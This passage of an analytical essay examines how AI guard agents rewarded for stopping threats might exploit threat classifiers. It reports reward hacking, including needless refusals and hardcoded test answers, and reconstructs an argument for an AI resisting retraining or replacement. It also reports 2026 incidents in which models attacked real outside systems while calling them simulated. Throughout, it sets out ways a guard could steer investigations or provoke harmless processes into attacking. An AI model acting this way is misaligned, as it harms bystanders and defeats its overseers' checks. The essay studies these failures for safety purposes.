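In the ReQueST method, the user judges imaginary behaviour before the agent does anything. A computer model of the environment generates four kinds of behaviour: what the classifier is least sure about, what it rates highest, what it rates lowest, and what is least like anything the user has labelled. The user labels each step, the classifier trains on the labels, and the cycle repeats. The highest-rated behaviour matters most here because generating it means running the agent's own search in advance and showing a person the results.

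In one test, the agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. It began each training run near the goal but started the final test near the trap. Two simpler methods used labels only for behaviour that occurred in training, so their classifiers recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST's classifier recognised all of them, and its agent never entered the trap. The test world was simple and built so that the simpler methods would struggle, and the "users" were programs that always gave the right label. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that real people might find imaginary cases much harder to label.

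More recently, *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured what happens when nobody corrects the errors. Bakshi and Bose tested simulated robots that plan with an evaluator trained on preference labels, which record which of two short clips of behaviour is better. At each step, the planner generates 256 variations on a policy that imitates earlier behaviour. The evaluator scores them, and the robot acts on a weighted average. A temperature setting determines how far the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring plans. Bakshi and Bose compared gentle and hard search, and also gave the planner a perfect evaluator that used the true score. The table gives the true score for each.

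| Task and labels | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd-sourced labels | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, crowd-sourced labels | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Searching harder made the robot worse at the real task in every row. The search itself was usually not the cause, since hard search hurt a planner with a perfect evaluator only in hopping. With the human labels, hard search failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, although the imitation policy it started from had opened it in 10 out of 10. In one recorded run, the arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it.

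The evaluator trained on human labels also had the highest test accuracy, agreeing with 97 percent of the labels that Bakshi and Bose had held out. But the planner needed an evaluator that could rank the planner's proposals, and test accuracy is a poor guide to that ability. One drawer evaluator had a test accuracy of 88 percent, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true scores.

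Unclear cases seem to have caused much of the trouble. The person who labelled the 300 pairs of clips couldn't decide about 55 of them. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the human labels with the true order for all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they left out 55 random pairs, but it never opened the drawer when they left out the 55 unclear ones. The planner was choosing between options that differed only slightly, so it depended on the comparisons that people find hardest.

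They also proved how bad the curse can get when errors don't follow a bell curve. If an evaluator's errors have a standard deviation *σ* across *N* proposals and the planner picks the highest-scoring one, its apparent gain can exceed its real gain by up to

*σ*√(*N* − 1).

When a planner picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 proposals, the evaluator's error on that pick can reach about 32 standard deviations, ten times the average under a bell curve. The worst case is an evaluator that is wrong about only one proposal, which the planner then picks. Suppose the guard's classifier scores the backup job at 0.50 for 999 ways of presenting it and at 1.00 for the last. The standard deviation is only about 0.016, which would make the classifier look very reliable, but a guard that tries all 1,000 will find the one that scores 1.00 and get permission to act.

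Harder search doesn't always do damage. On a window-opening task, it raised the true score from 295 to between 375 and 392. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search also became safe on the drawer task, though not on the plate task. A more powerful search method may not exploit an evaluator more, either. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the slope of the predicted reward with planners that try random variations. Predicted reward exceeded actual reward by similar amounts for all of them, and there was no evidence that a hybrid of the two exploited the model more than random variation did.

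Combining several evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that training them from different starting points doesn't guarantee this for the inputs that optimization reaches. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among their five evaluators understated the real error by a factor of up to 2.8, because all five had learned from the same labels.

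The robots were simulated, the evaluators were small and most results come from only 10 runs. The planners were built to maximise a rating, so the experiment can't show whether agents in general would adopt that goal. It does show that high test accuracy is poor evidence that an evaluator will stay accurate when an agent is trying to maximise its rating.

### Rewarding a model for seeing danger

An agent can also end up exploiting an evaluator without planning to, because training searches too. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in a task close to threat classification. They gave a model a picture and a question, and it had to answer if the request was harmless and refuse if it was risky. Some requests were ambiguous, which here means that another AI model had rated their risk as low or medium. Yao and colleagues deliberately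 used a reward that favoured refusal:

| Type of request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |

The reward therefore favoured refusing ambiguous requests, and a model that refused them had correctly learned what it was trained to do. Refusing a benign request is more surprising, because the reward penalised it. This may have happened because the model couldn't tell benign requests from risky ones. In that case, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that a request is risky exceeds one in three. About 36 percent of the clear training requests were risky, so a model that refused all of them would gain about 0.12 per request, while one that answered them all would lose the same amount. A small penalty for every word further favoured short refusals.

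Yao and colleagues trained versions of the open model Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A much larger model judged whether each response was reward hacking, such as a needless refusal, a stock phrase or an answer that ignored the picture. With the reward above, the 2-billion-parameter model hacked on 42.6 percent of a test set that contained only clear requests, and a version trained and tested on sets that also included ambiguous requests hacked on 48.1 percent. The rates for the 4-billion-parameter model were 33.2 and 39.3 percent.

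The 48.1 percent figure covers all 512 requests in the mixed set, only 182 of which were ambiguous. If the rate on the other 330 was still 42.6 percent, the rate on the ambiguous ones would have been about 58 percent. This is only a rough estimate, because the 48.1 and 42.6 percent figures come from models with different training data.

A better reward and a larger model both helped. The improved reward gave credit for covering the words of a reference answer and was slightly higher for answering ambiguous requests than for refusing them.

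| Parameters | Original reward, clear requests | Improved reward, clear requests | Improved reward, mixed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 15.8% |

The last two columns are probably the best evidence here about unclear cases. The improved reward no longer favored refusing ambiguous requests, but hacking was still more common at every model size when the data included them. Increasing model size alone did not fix the original reward, since training with it made 54.9 percent of responses worse than before even at 32 billion parameters.

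Yao and colleagues then gave extra reward to responses that mentioned things visible in the picture, which they checked by matching keywords. Hacking rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at every size, apparently because a model can list objects without using them in its answer. When a strong AI model did the checking instead, hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. They attribute the difference to the quality of the check, but the second test used questions about charts, so the change of task could also have contributed. The keyword result suggests that requiring a guard to cite evidence of a threat might just teach it which evidence to cite.

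These models all belong to one family and are small by late 2026 standards, and the hacking rates come from an AI judge. The experiment is also better evidence about the effects of a lopsided reward than about a search for a classifier's blind spots, though a guard that gains whenever it permits something has a lopsided reward too.

### Whether training concentrates on unclear cases

Yao and colleagues cite a theoretical result to explain why hacking was more common with ambiguous data. They write that Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that training naturally focuses on ambiguous prompts, the ones most vulnerable to reward hacking. This overstates the result. Heckel and colleagues were studying how models learn mathematics, and by "ambiguous" they mean tasks at which the model currently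 succeeds some of the time. Their result does not cover reward hacking or disputed labels.

What they describe follows from the way common training methods work. The model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens whatever distinguished the successes from the failures. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate *ρ*, the weight a task receives is proportional to

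*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)

in one common method, RLOO, and to the square root of this in another, GRPO. With RLOO, a task that the model solves half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it solves 1 percent of the time gets about 0.01.

Training gives weight to requests on which the model's success rate varies between attempts, and these aren't always the requests people find ambiguous. If people disagree about a picture but the model always refuses to discuss it, the success rate doesn't vary and the picture gets no weight. A clear question that the model finds difficult may get a lot. When the model is undecided about an unclear case and so refuses it on only some attempts, training would push hard towards whichever response the reward favours.

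This could matter for a guard in training. If an attempt counts as a success when the guard obtains permission to shut a process down, processes far below the threshold would almost never yield a success and flagrant attackers almost always would, so both would get little weight. Most of the weight would fall on processes that cross the threshold only sometimes, depending on what the guard does, so training would concentrate on the cases where the guard's influence over the score makes the most difference. This is an inference from the formula, and Heckel and colleagues did not test anything like it. The focus is also a choice, since they propose other weightings that put more emphasis on tasks the model usually fails.

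### Ambiguous programming problems

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first published in November 2025, offers another comparison between clear and unclear cases. It gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems along with the files used to test their solutions. An agent could cheat by hardcoding, or writing the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. Nine problems were ambiguous, either because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers or because some tests contradicted the instructions.

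| Agent | Hardcoding on 145 clear problems | Hardcoding on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22% |

The gap is large, but the right-hand column represents only four, three and two problems. With so few, the true rate for Codex could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 79 percent. Some of the ambiguous problems also had arbitrary expected answers, so an agent could hardly pass them without cheating. Part of the increase may therefore reflect the lack of an honest way to succeed, rather than the ambiguity itself. A guard trying to get the weather simulation's machines also has no honest way to succeed.

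Gabor and colleagues compared their results with an earlier benchmark whose tests demanded wrong answers. GPT-5 cheated in about 0 percent of cases on that benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 5 percent. They suggest that models may be more willing to hardcode an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is false. If so, an agent may be more willing to exploit an evaluator when it can defend the result, just as staff at German hospitals were more willing to take a few grams off a baby's recorded weight when the baby needed expensive care. A guard would have that kind of defence when a threat is unclear. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

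The three agents in the table are now old. Gabor and colleagues also tested other models, including some newer ones, and found no clear overall trend over time. Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less on both clear and ambiguous problems, but they may instead cheat on harder tasks that the benchmark doesn't include.

None of these experiments tested an agent that could use force against someone else once it labeled them a threat. The robots' evaluators rated the robots' own plans, and the coding agents gamed tests of their own work. The models that learned to classify harmless pictures as dangerous could only refuse to answer. A direct test would let a guard agent choose how to present harmless processes to a fixed classifier, while the experimenters varied how much the agent gained from shutting each one down.

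## How competitors and bystanders come to be treated as threats

A guard can gain permission to use force against harmless parties even when its threat classifier works as it should. The guard might choose investigations that point to guilt, broaden its definition of a threat, or provoke a harmless party until that party attacks. Competitors, such as the student whose weather simulation occupies 40 machines, are the most exposed because they want the same resources as the guard, although they attack no one. Bystanders can also be treated as threats.

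### Choosing what to investigate

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out how far an investigator can sway a rational judge without lying. In their example, the judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, and so convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants only convictions and may choose any investigation, but the judge knows which one was chosen, and the prosecutor must report the result honestly.

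Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody. If the investigation settles every case, the judge convicts the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with a test that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this test implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant has exactly a one-half probability of being guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict all 60.

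The judge reasons correctly but gains nothing from the investigation. The verdict is right for the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones who go free, or 70 out of 100 cases. Acquitting everybody would have been right just as often. Lauwers and Van Cayseele point out in *Who is afraid of Bayesian persuasion?* that the model leaves out a third party, the innocent people who get convicted.

There is a limit to this kind of persuasion. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases it gives a score of *s*, a share *s* really are threats. The average score in a group then equals the share of threats in the group, *p*. If a fraction *F* of the group scores at or above the threshold *t*, those cases alone contribute at least *F* × *t* to the average, so

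*Ft* ≤ *p*, or equivalently *F* ≤ *p*/*t*.

For the prosecutor this gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the 60 percent conviction rate is the highest possible. On the computing cluster, 20 of the 1,000 processes are hostile and the threshold is 0.8. The limit is 0.02/0.8 = 0.025, or 25 processes on average, five of them harmless, and a higher threshold would lower it.

| Threshold | Most processes the guard can get flagged | Harmless processes among them |
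|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 21 | 1 |

This is much better than when the guard could push scores directly. At *G* = 3, the cluster's classifier flagged 80 harmless processes, because it was badly calibrated to begin with and did not account for what the guard was doing.

Even so, the operators may get no benefit from a guard that reaches the limit. Suppose they chose 0.8 because they consider a wrongful shutdown four times as bad as a missed attack. The harm from five wrongful shutdowns then equals the benefit of stopping 20 attacks, so the operators would be no worse off if the guard had never shut anything down. The guard, meanwhile, gets 25 shutdowns, five more than a full investigation would have justified.

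### What the limit depends on

The limit holds only if the classifier allows for the guard's strategy, as the judge does, and this condition is hard to meet. Suppose a scan raises an alarm for 90 percent of hostile processes and 10 percent of harmless ones, and that repeated scans are independent. The guard runs ten scans on every process and passes on only the alarms. A classifier that starts from the 2 percent share of attackers and treats each alarm as if no other scans had been run reaches a score of about 0.94 after three alarms.

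About 7 percent of harmless processes will set off at least three alarms in ten scans, so the guard gets about 69 of them flagged along with nearly all the hostile ones. All of these alarms really occurred. If the classifier also received the seven scans that found nothing, it would give a process with three alarms a score close to zero, since a hostile process would almost always set off more. The classifier's formula is correct for the scans it receives, but its results are wrong because somebody else chooses those scans.

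The limit also doesn't determine *which* harmless processes get flagged. Suppose all 20 attackers are small programs and the classifier ignores size. The guard could favour tests that tend to raise alarms for large simulations, so that the five harmless processes the limit allows are simulations occupying 40 machines each. Removing them would free 200 machines. An auditor would find that 80 percent of the 25 flagged processes were hostile, as the threshold guarantees, although every large process among them was harmless. To protect the guard's competitors, the classifier would have to be calibrated separately for large processes. If none of those are hostile, the limit for that group is zero.

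How much an investigator can gain depends heavily on how unclear the cases are. Suppose 100 processes each have a 40 percent chance of being hostile on current evidence. With a threshold of 0.8, a full investigation would lead to 40 shutdowns and a selective one to as many as 50. If each process had a 1 percent chance instead, a selective investigation would lead to at most 1.25 shutdowns, so the investigator could gain very little.

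Jain and Whitmeyer (2021) found in *Whose Bias?* that a guard with accurate beliefs isn't always safer than one that suspects everybody. In their model, law enforcement spends resources gathering evidence to secure a conviction, and a decision-maker convicts if their belief in the defendant's guilt exceeds a threshold. An innocent defendant is always better off with an unbiased decision-maker, but may prefer investigators who start out overconfident of guilt to unbiased ones, perhaps because an investigator who expects a thorough test to confirm guilt is more willing to run it. For a given amount of bias, the defendant may still prefer the decision-maker to have it instead of the investigators. Correcting a guard's beliefs is therefore not a substitute for removing its interest in the result.

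### Treating a rival as a danger

A guard that reasons about its own job could also come to think that its competitors are threats:

1. I protect the users.
2. Whatever weakens me puts the users in danger.
3. The weather simulation takes up machines that I could use, so it weakens me.
4. Therefore the simulation puts the users in danger, which makes it a threat.

The first premise is true, and the third is true in a loose sense. The second fails because "puts the users in danger" is ambiguous. It can mean that harm is more likely than it would be if the guard had more resources, or that the party itself is about to harm someone. The premise is plausible only in the first sense, but the permission to defend applies only in the second.

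For example, suppose the guard stops 95 percent of attacks with its current machines and would stop 96 percent if it also had the student's 40 machines. Out of 20 attacks, an average of 1 succeeds now, and 0.8 would succeed with the extra machines. Leaving the simulation running therefore means 0.2 more successful attacks on average. But the attackers commit those attacks. The simulation sends nothing into anybody's memory, and ending it would stop attackers only if the guard then used the machines to do so.

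The argument also implies far too many threats. Every user's program takes up machines that the guard could use, so on this reasoning all the users endanger one another. The operators also endanger them by limiting the guard's budget, and so do the guard's own jobs by taking up machines. If the guard really needed 40 more machines for protection, it could pause those jobs first, which would cross nobody's boundary.

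Some ways of weakening a guard do make someone a threat. A person who disables the guard so that a thief can get at the users' files is contributing to the theft, much as a lookout contributes to a bank robbery, and the operators would want the guard to resist. Whether weakening the guard makes someone a threat depends partly on their purpose and partly on what belongs to the guard. If the operators have reserved 100 machines for security scans, a program that seizes them takes something from the guard and, indirectly, from the users, but a student's simulation takes nothing from the guard if it runs on machines the operators assigned to the student.

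The argument is most tempting when a protector has no backup. Neyman has a better reason than the guard does for restricting a night watchman's rivals, because a superintelligence that outgrew the watchman might be able to attack anyone unopposed. The danger would be what it could do to people, which is separate from its effect on the watchman's income. A watchman with its own business could find the two hard to separate, because another company's AI that won a large share of that business would both reduce the watchman's income and become more powerful.

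A threat classifier could learn the wider meaning from its examples. Attackers often try to disable security software early on, so many of the cases that people label as threats will include a drop in the guard's capacity. If few of the harmless examples include such a drop, the classifier may learn to treat it as a sign of danger. It would then give the simulation a higher threat score because the simulation slows the guard down. The operators would consider this an ordinary false positive, but the guard could easily justify it.

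### An AI that defends itself against its users

An AI with a broad enough concept of threat could count even its own users as threats. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI can follow a respectable moral theory and still be dangerous. He makes this case about deontology, the family of theories in which duties and permissions don't depend mainly on how good the consequences are. Deontology seems a natural choice for a safe AI because it includes strong rules against harming people.

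Many deontologists accept the principle that the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a similar benefit. Anyone who creates a new person causes that person both pain and pleasure. If the pleasure doesn't outweigh the pain by a very wide margin, the principle seems to forbid having children. Some philosophers defend this conclusion, which is known as anti-natalism. An AI that accepted anti-natalism would have good reason to expect people to use the AI for what it considers a terrible wrong, such as settling other galaxies or mass-producing digital minds.

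D'Alessandro describes how an anti-natalist AI might appeal to self-defense. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard reads Kant as allowing special principles for dealing with evil. A person may lie to a would-be murderer who asks where the victim is, because by telling the truth they would become "a tool of evil". The AI could see itself in the same position. It would then regard neutralising anyone who planned to use it to create huge numbers of people as self-defense, even if it thought this would otherwise be immoral.

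The AI in this case may well be right that its users have these plans, and it isn't after their resources. It sees them as attackers because of a moral theory, combined with the idea that involving it in a wrong is a way of attacking it. A classifier for boundary violations would detect none. The defense permission would therefore protect the users as long as the classifier decided what counts as a threat, but not if the AI could substitute its own interpretation.

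D'Alessandro argues that such an AI might not be able to rely on refusing or shutting itself down. Developers would probably replace it if it kept refusing, and they might have deliberately made it unable to shut itself down because earlier systems did so too readily. If the AI regards its successor as a future version of itself, it has a reason to prevent the replacement.

Another objection comes from within deontology. On the most popular view, each agent's duties concern its own acts, so nobody may kill one person to stop others from killing five. An AI that held this view would presumably not attack people to stop them from having children. But some philosophers think agents should break a rule now if that prevents them from breaking it more often later. An AI that agreed with them would compare the roughly 10 billion people alive today with the 10²³ or more that it might otherwise help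 to create.

The argument has many steps, and an AI could reject any of them. D'Alessandro suspects that most people who found that their favourite theory allowed human extinction would take this as strong evidence against the theory. He doesn't think we can rely on an AI to do the same. Current language models may be more likely to do so than the systems he had in mind, because they have learned from a great deal of human writing.

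A guard could face a much milder version of the case if the operators planned to retrain it to let a university inspect its own students' files, which the guard currently counts as a violation. If the guard thinks of the retrained system as itself, it might conclude that the operators are about to turn it into an attacker, and that stopping them is part of protecting the users.

### Provoking a real attack

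A guard can also turn a harmless process into a threat by treating it as one. Some of the processes on the cluster might be AI agents with work of their own to finish. If the guard keeps cutting one of them off from its files, the agent may start taking what it needs from other users.

Suppose the cluster has a perfect threat classifier, which gives a score of 1 to every process that is about to attack and 0 to every other. The 20 hostile processes attack whether or not they are provoked. The 980 harmless processes include 100 agents that would each attack 30 percent of the time if provoked. The guard loses 0.1 for each provocation and gains 1 for each process it shuts down. It therefore gains an average of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per provocation, so it provokes all 100 agents.

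| | No provocation | With provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks begun | 20 | 50 |
| Attacks stopped | 20 | 50 |
| Processes shut down that weren't attacking | 0 | 0 |
| Guard's net gain | 20 | 40 |

The penalty *H* for shutting down a harmless process makes no difference, because none of the 50 is harmless when the guard shuts it down. Unlike with the German birth weights and the American drug cases, independent evidence wouldn't expose the guard, because the attacks really happened. It would look to the operators as if the cluster had become more dangerous and the guard had handled it well. If they then gave the guard more power, it could provoke more processes.

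A perfect classifier fails here because it predicts only whether a process will attack unless someone stops it. The operators also need to know whether the process would have attacked if the guard had left it alone. The 30 provoked agents will attack unless stopped but would not have attacked if left alone, and predicting attacks more accurately doesn't help the operators identify which ones the guard provoked.

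Criminal law has to deal with people who deliberately turn others into threats. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, gives the example of a provocateur who taunts someone into attacking unlawfully in order to kill them in self-defense. The law mostly denies the provocateur the defense, on the principle that they have "unclean hands". Most criminal law theorists would instead allow the defense for the killing and punish the provocateur for contriving that defense.

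The Model Penal Code, a template the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures, has a narrow rule of the first kind. Under section 3.04, people can't claim self-defense for using deadly force if they provoked the attack in the same encounter with the purpose of causing death or serious bodily injury. A person who starts a fistfight without that purpose and then faces a knife doesn't lose the defense under this rule.

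Alexander (2021), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, thinks there is no theoretical puzzle. A person acts at several moments, and we can judge how culpable they are at each one. The provocateur may be blameless once their life is in danger, but this has no bearing on whether they were culpable earlier. As Alexander interprets it, the Model Penal Code gets this nearly right.

Turning this into law is harder. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, drafted statutes to do it but conceded that they raise troublesome questions about complexity and proof. The most promising solutions also have constitutional problems. Robinson concluded that the American criminal justice system limits how much of a good theory can become workable doctrine.

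For a guard, the theorists' approach seems better than the law's. A human provocateur who loses the right of self-defense suffers the consequences personally, but if a guard lost its defense permission after provoking an agent, its users would suffer them, because the guard would have to stand by while a real attacker was in their files. It makes more sense to let the guard stop the attack and then hold the provocation against it. But this requires someone to review what the guard did before the attack, which no threat score records.

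A legal test of purpose also fits guards poorly. The guard in the example acts to gain computing capacity, not to injure anyone. A guard that learned during training to cut agents off may have no purpose in doing so. If cutting agents off happened to come before profitable shutdowns, training would strengthen the habit just as it strengthened the long scans.

Provocation is also a problem when the response is aimed only at the guard. Suppose the guard tries to shut down a harmless agent, and the agent disables the guard in self-defense. The guard is the attacker in this case, but the people who labelled the training data probably marked nearly every attack on a security system as a threat, so the classifier would probably classify the agent as one.

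### The security dilemma

A guard can provoke others without seeking to gain anything. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis described in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. When those states arm in response, the first state may end up in more danger than before.

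Suppose an AI agent on the cluster loses 10 points if the guard shuts it down and 2 if it tries to disable the guard first. Striking first is better if the agent thinks the chance of being shut down is above 20 percent. It initially puts the chance at 10 percent and leaves the guard alone. The guard then acquires a faster way to shut down programs, which it intends to use only on attackers. The agent can't be sure of that intention, so it raises its estimate to 25 percent and plans to strike. A perfect classifier detects the plan, and the guard shuts the agent down. Both wanted only to keep running, but the agent's fear of being shut down led it to make the plan that got it shut down.

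Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. An AI guard could easily create both conditions. It protects users through its power to shut other parties down, and those parties can't tell from the power itself whether the guard plans to attack or defend. On a computer, whoever acts first may also win outright, which favors attacking. A guard that relied on encryption would give other parties less reason for alarm, because it wouldn't need the power to shut them down.

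The dilemma would be more serious among several guards, as in the coalition that davidad hopes for, because each member would have reason to worry that the others might mistake it for a rogue. AI systems do have some advantages over states. They might be able to inspect each other's code, or let a third party check that a new capability works only under agreed conditions. Either would help an observer tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

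### Two assessments of AI incidents in 2026

In the closest documented behaviour, AI models got around a prohibition by labelling real targets "simulated" rather than "threats". Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity exercises describes tests in which models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and the models attacked real outside systems.

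Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To check whether this was an honest mistake, researchers showed the result of each of its actions to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1 percent of its actions. It was evidently able to understand the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of its task.

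The researchers also paused a record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after committing to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged that it might be in up to 88 percent of its answers, but later it rarely did. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 percent. Asking the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read raised the rate of admission from 13 to 27 percent.

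In another experiment, the researchers strengthened the evidence that the systems were real. Just before committing to its plan, the model now said the target might be real in more of the runs, up from about 11 to 88 percent. It went outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time regardless. It gave up its original route in every run only when told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, and in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

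Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It seems to have acted more on an unexamined assumption than from a determined effort to explain evidence away.

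UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) deals with a separate case. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, deliberately left internet access on while testing Mythos 5 in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that were outside the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it targeted a software project's maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. No harm resulted.

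*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, the full technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), describes resuming that run with simulated tools. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. With about four edits, the model usually said, when asked separately, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

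Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers have one too. Another was that the exercise must have a solution and the other routes looked blocked, so the maintainer had to be part of it. This reasoning is circular, and it resembles the guard's argument about its competitor because both infer something about another party from what the task needs. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

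The two assessments seem to disagree about whether telling the model the truth makes any difference. They studied different incidents, and where the information appeared may explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic put its unambiguous statement in the model's most recent results, whereas AISI put its edits in a summary of past work. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's scope stopped the model at once in 90 percent of runs when it came last, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns after it.

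The models were carrying out attacks as an exercise, and calling a target simulated implied that there was nobody to harm. They didn't claim that the maintainer or the companies were dangerous, and they had no permission to act in defense that such a claim could unlock. Calling a party a threat accepts that it is real but removes its protection because of the danger it supposedly poses. There was also no separate classifier with a threshold, so the models' own reasoning determined whether they continued. The incidents are therefore better evidence about a guard that judges threats for itself than about one that has to satisfy an independent classifier.

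It may be hard to keep a threat classifier independent of the guard, though. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A threat classifier that relied on the guard's account of a process could fail in the same way.

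AISI's researchers suspect that training favoured models that reach conclusions partly because acting on those conclusions helps to complete the task. They call their evidence for this indirect, and Anthropic's finding that biased reasoning did not increase during training is some evidence against it. Both assessments depend heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour.

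The problem extends beyond one model. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to complete an attack on someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The rate was 1 percent or less for the other four, including all three newer Anthropic models. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because it correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, so their low rates could reflect better behaviour or better detection of tests.

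## Evidence from people rewarded for finding threats

The models in the 2026 incidents were not rewarded for calling anyone a threat, but armies and police forces have rewarded people for doing so. The Colombian army rewarded soldiers for killing guerrillas, and some units killed civilians and presented the bodies as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these cases "false positives". In experiments with pictures of faces, psychologists have found that people's idea of a threat can also widen without any reward for widening it. A guard's records might look much the same in either case, but removing the reward would stop only the errors it causes.

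### Rewards for killing guerrillas

After Álvaro Uribe won Colombia's presidency in 2002, he stepped up the war against left-wing guerrillas. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes the rewards that followed, including money, medals, holidays and promotions. One soldier said that a killing earned his unit 15 days off, and that soldiers tried to earn leave before important holidays. A secret army directive of November 2005 set payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups. The payments were officially for informants, but the directive didn't exclude soldiers, and some collected them. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders but set no limit for lower-ranking fighters. Nobody had to authorise an operation beforehand, and intelligence gathered afterwards could justify a killing.

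Soldiers abducted civilians or lured them to remote places, killed them and put weapons on the bodies. Investigators later found bodies with boots on the wrong feet and fingers on the triggers of guns that nobody had fired. A United Nations investigator cited estimates that up to 98.5 percent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. Soldiers gained from the label, could produce it easily and were rarely punished when it was false. The same three conditions give a guard its incentive.

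Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. Acemoglu and colleagues use records from a Jesuit organisation that documented 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011, a count they consider conservative. The United Nations human rights office estimated that there might be up to 5,000 in the Uribe years. In 2021 Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court created by the 2016 peace agreement, put the number at at least 6,402 for 2002 to 2008. In September 2025 the court sentenced 12 former soldiers to up to eight years of restorative work for their part in 135 killings.

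### What the rewards should do in theory

In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, an officer can put effort into killing guerrillas or into killing civilians and passing them off as guerrillas. Superiors see only one total, in which a dead civilian counts for a fraction *α* of a dead guerrilla. The weaker the courts, the higher *α* is, because fewer false reports come to light. Write *s* for the strength of the rewards and *π* for how much the officer cares about them. In the simplest version, where neither kind of effort affects the cost of the other and no civilian dies by accident, the officer chooses

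effort on guerrillas = *πs*/*c*₁ and effort on civilians = *πsα*/*c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ set how fast the cost of each kind of effort rises.

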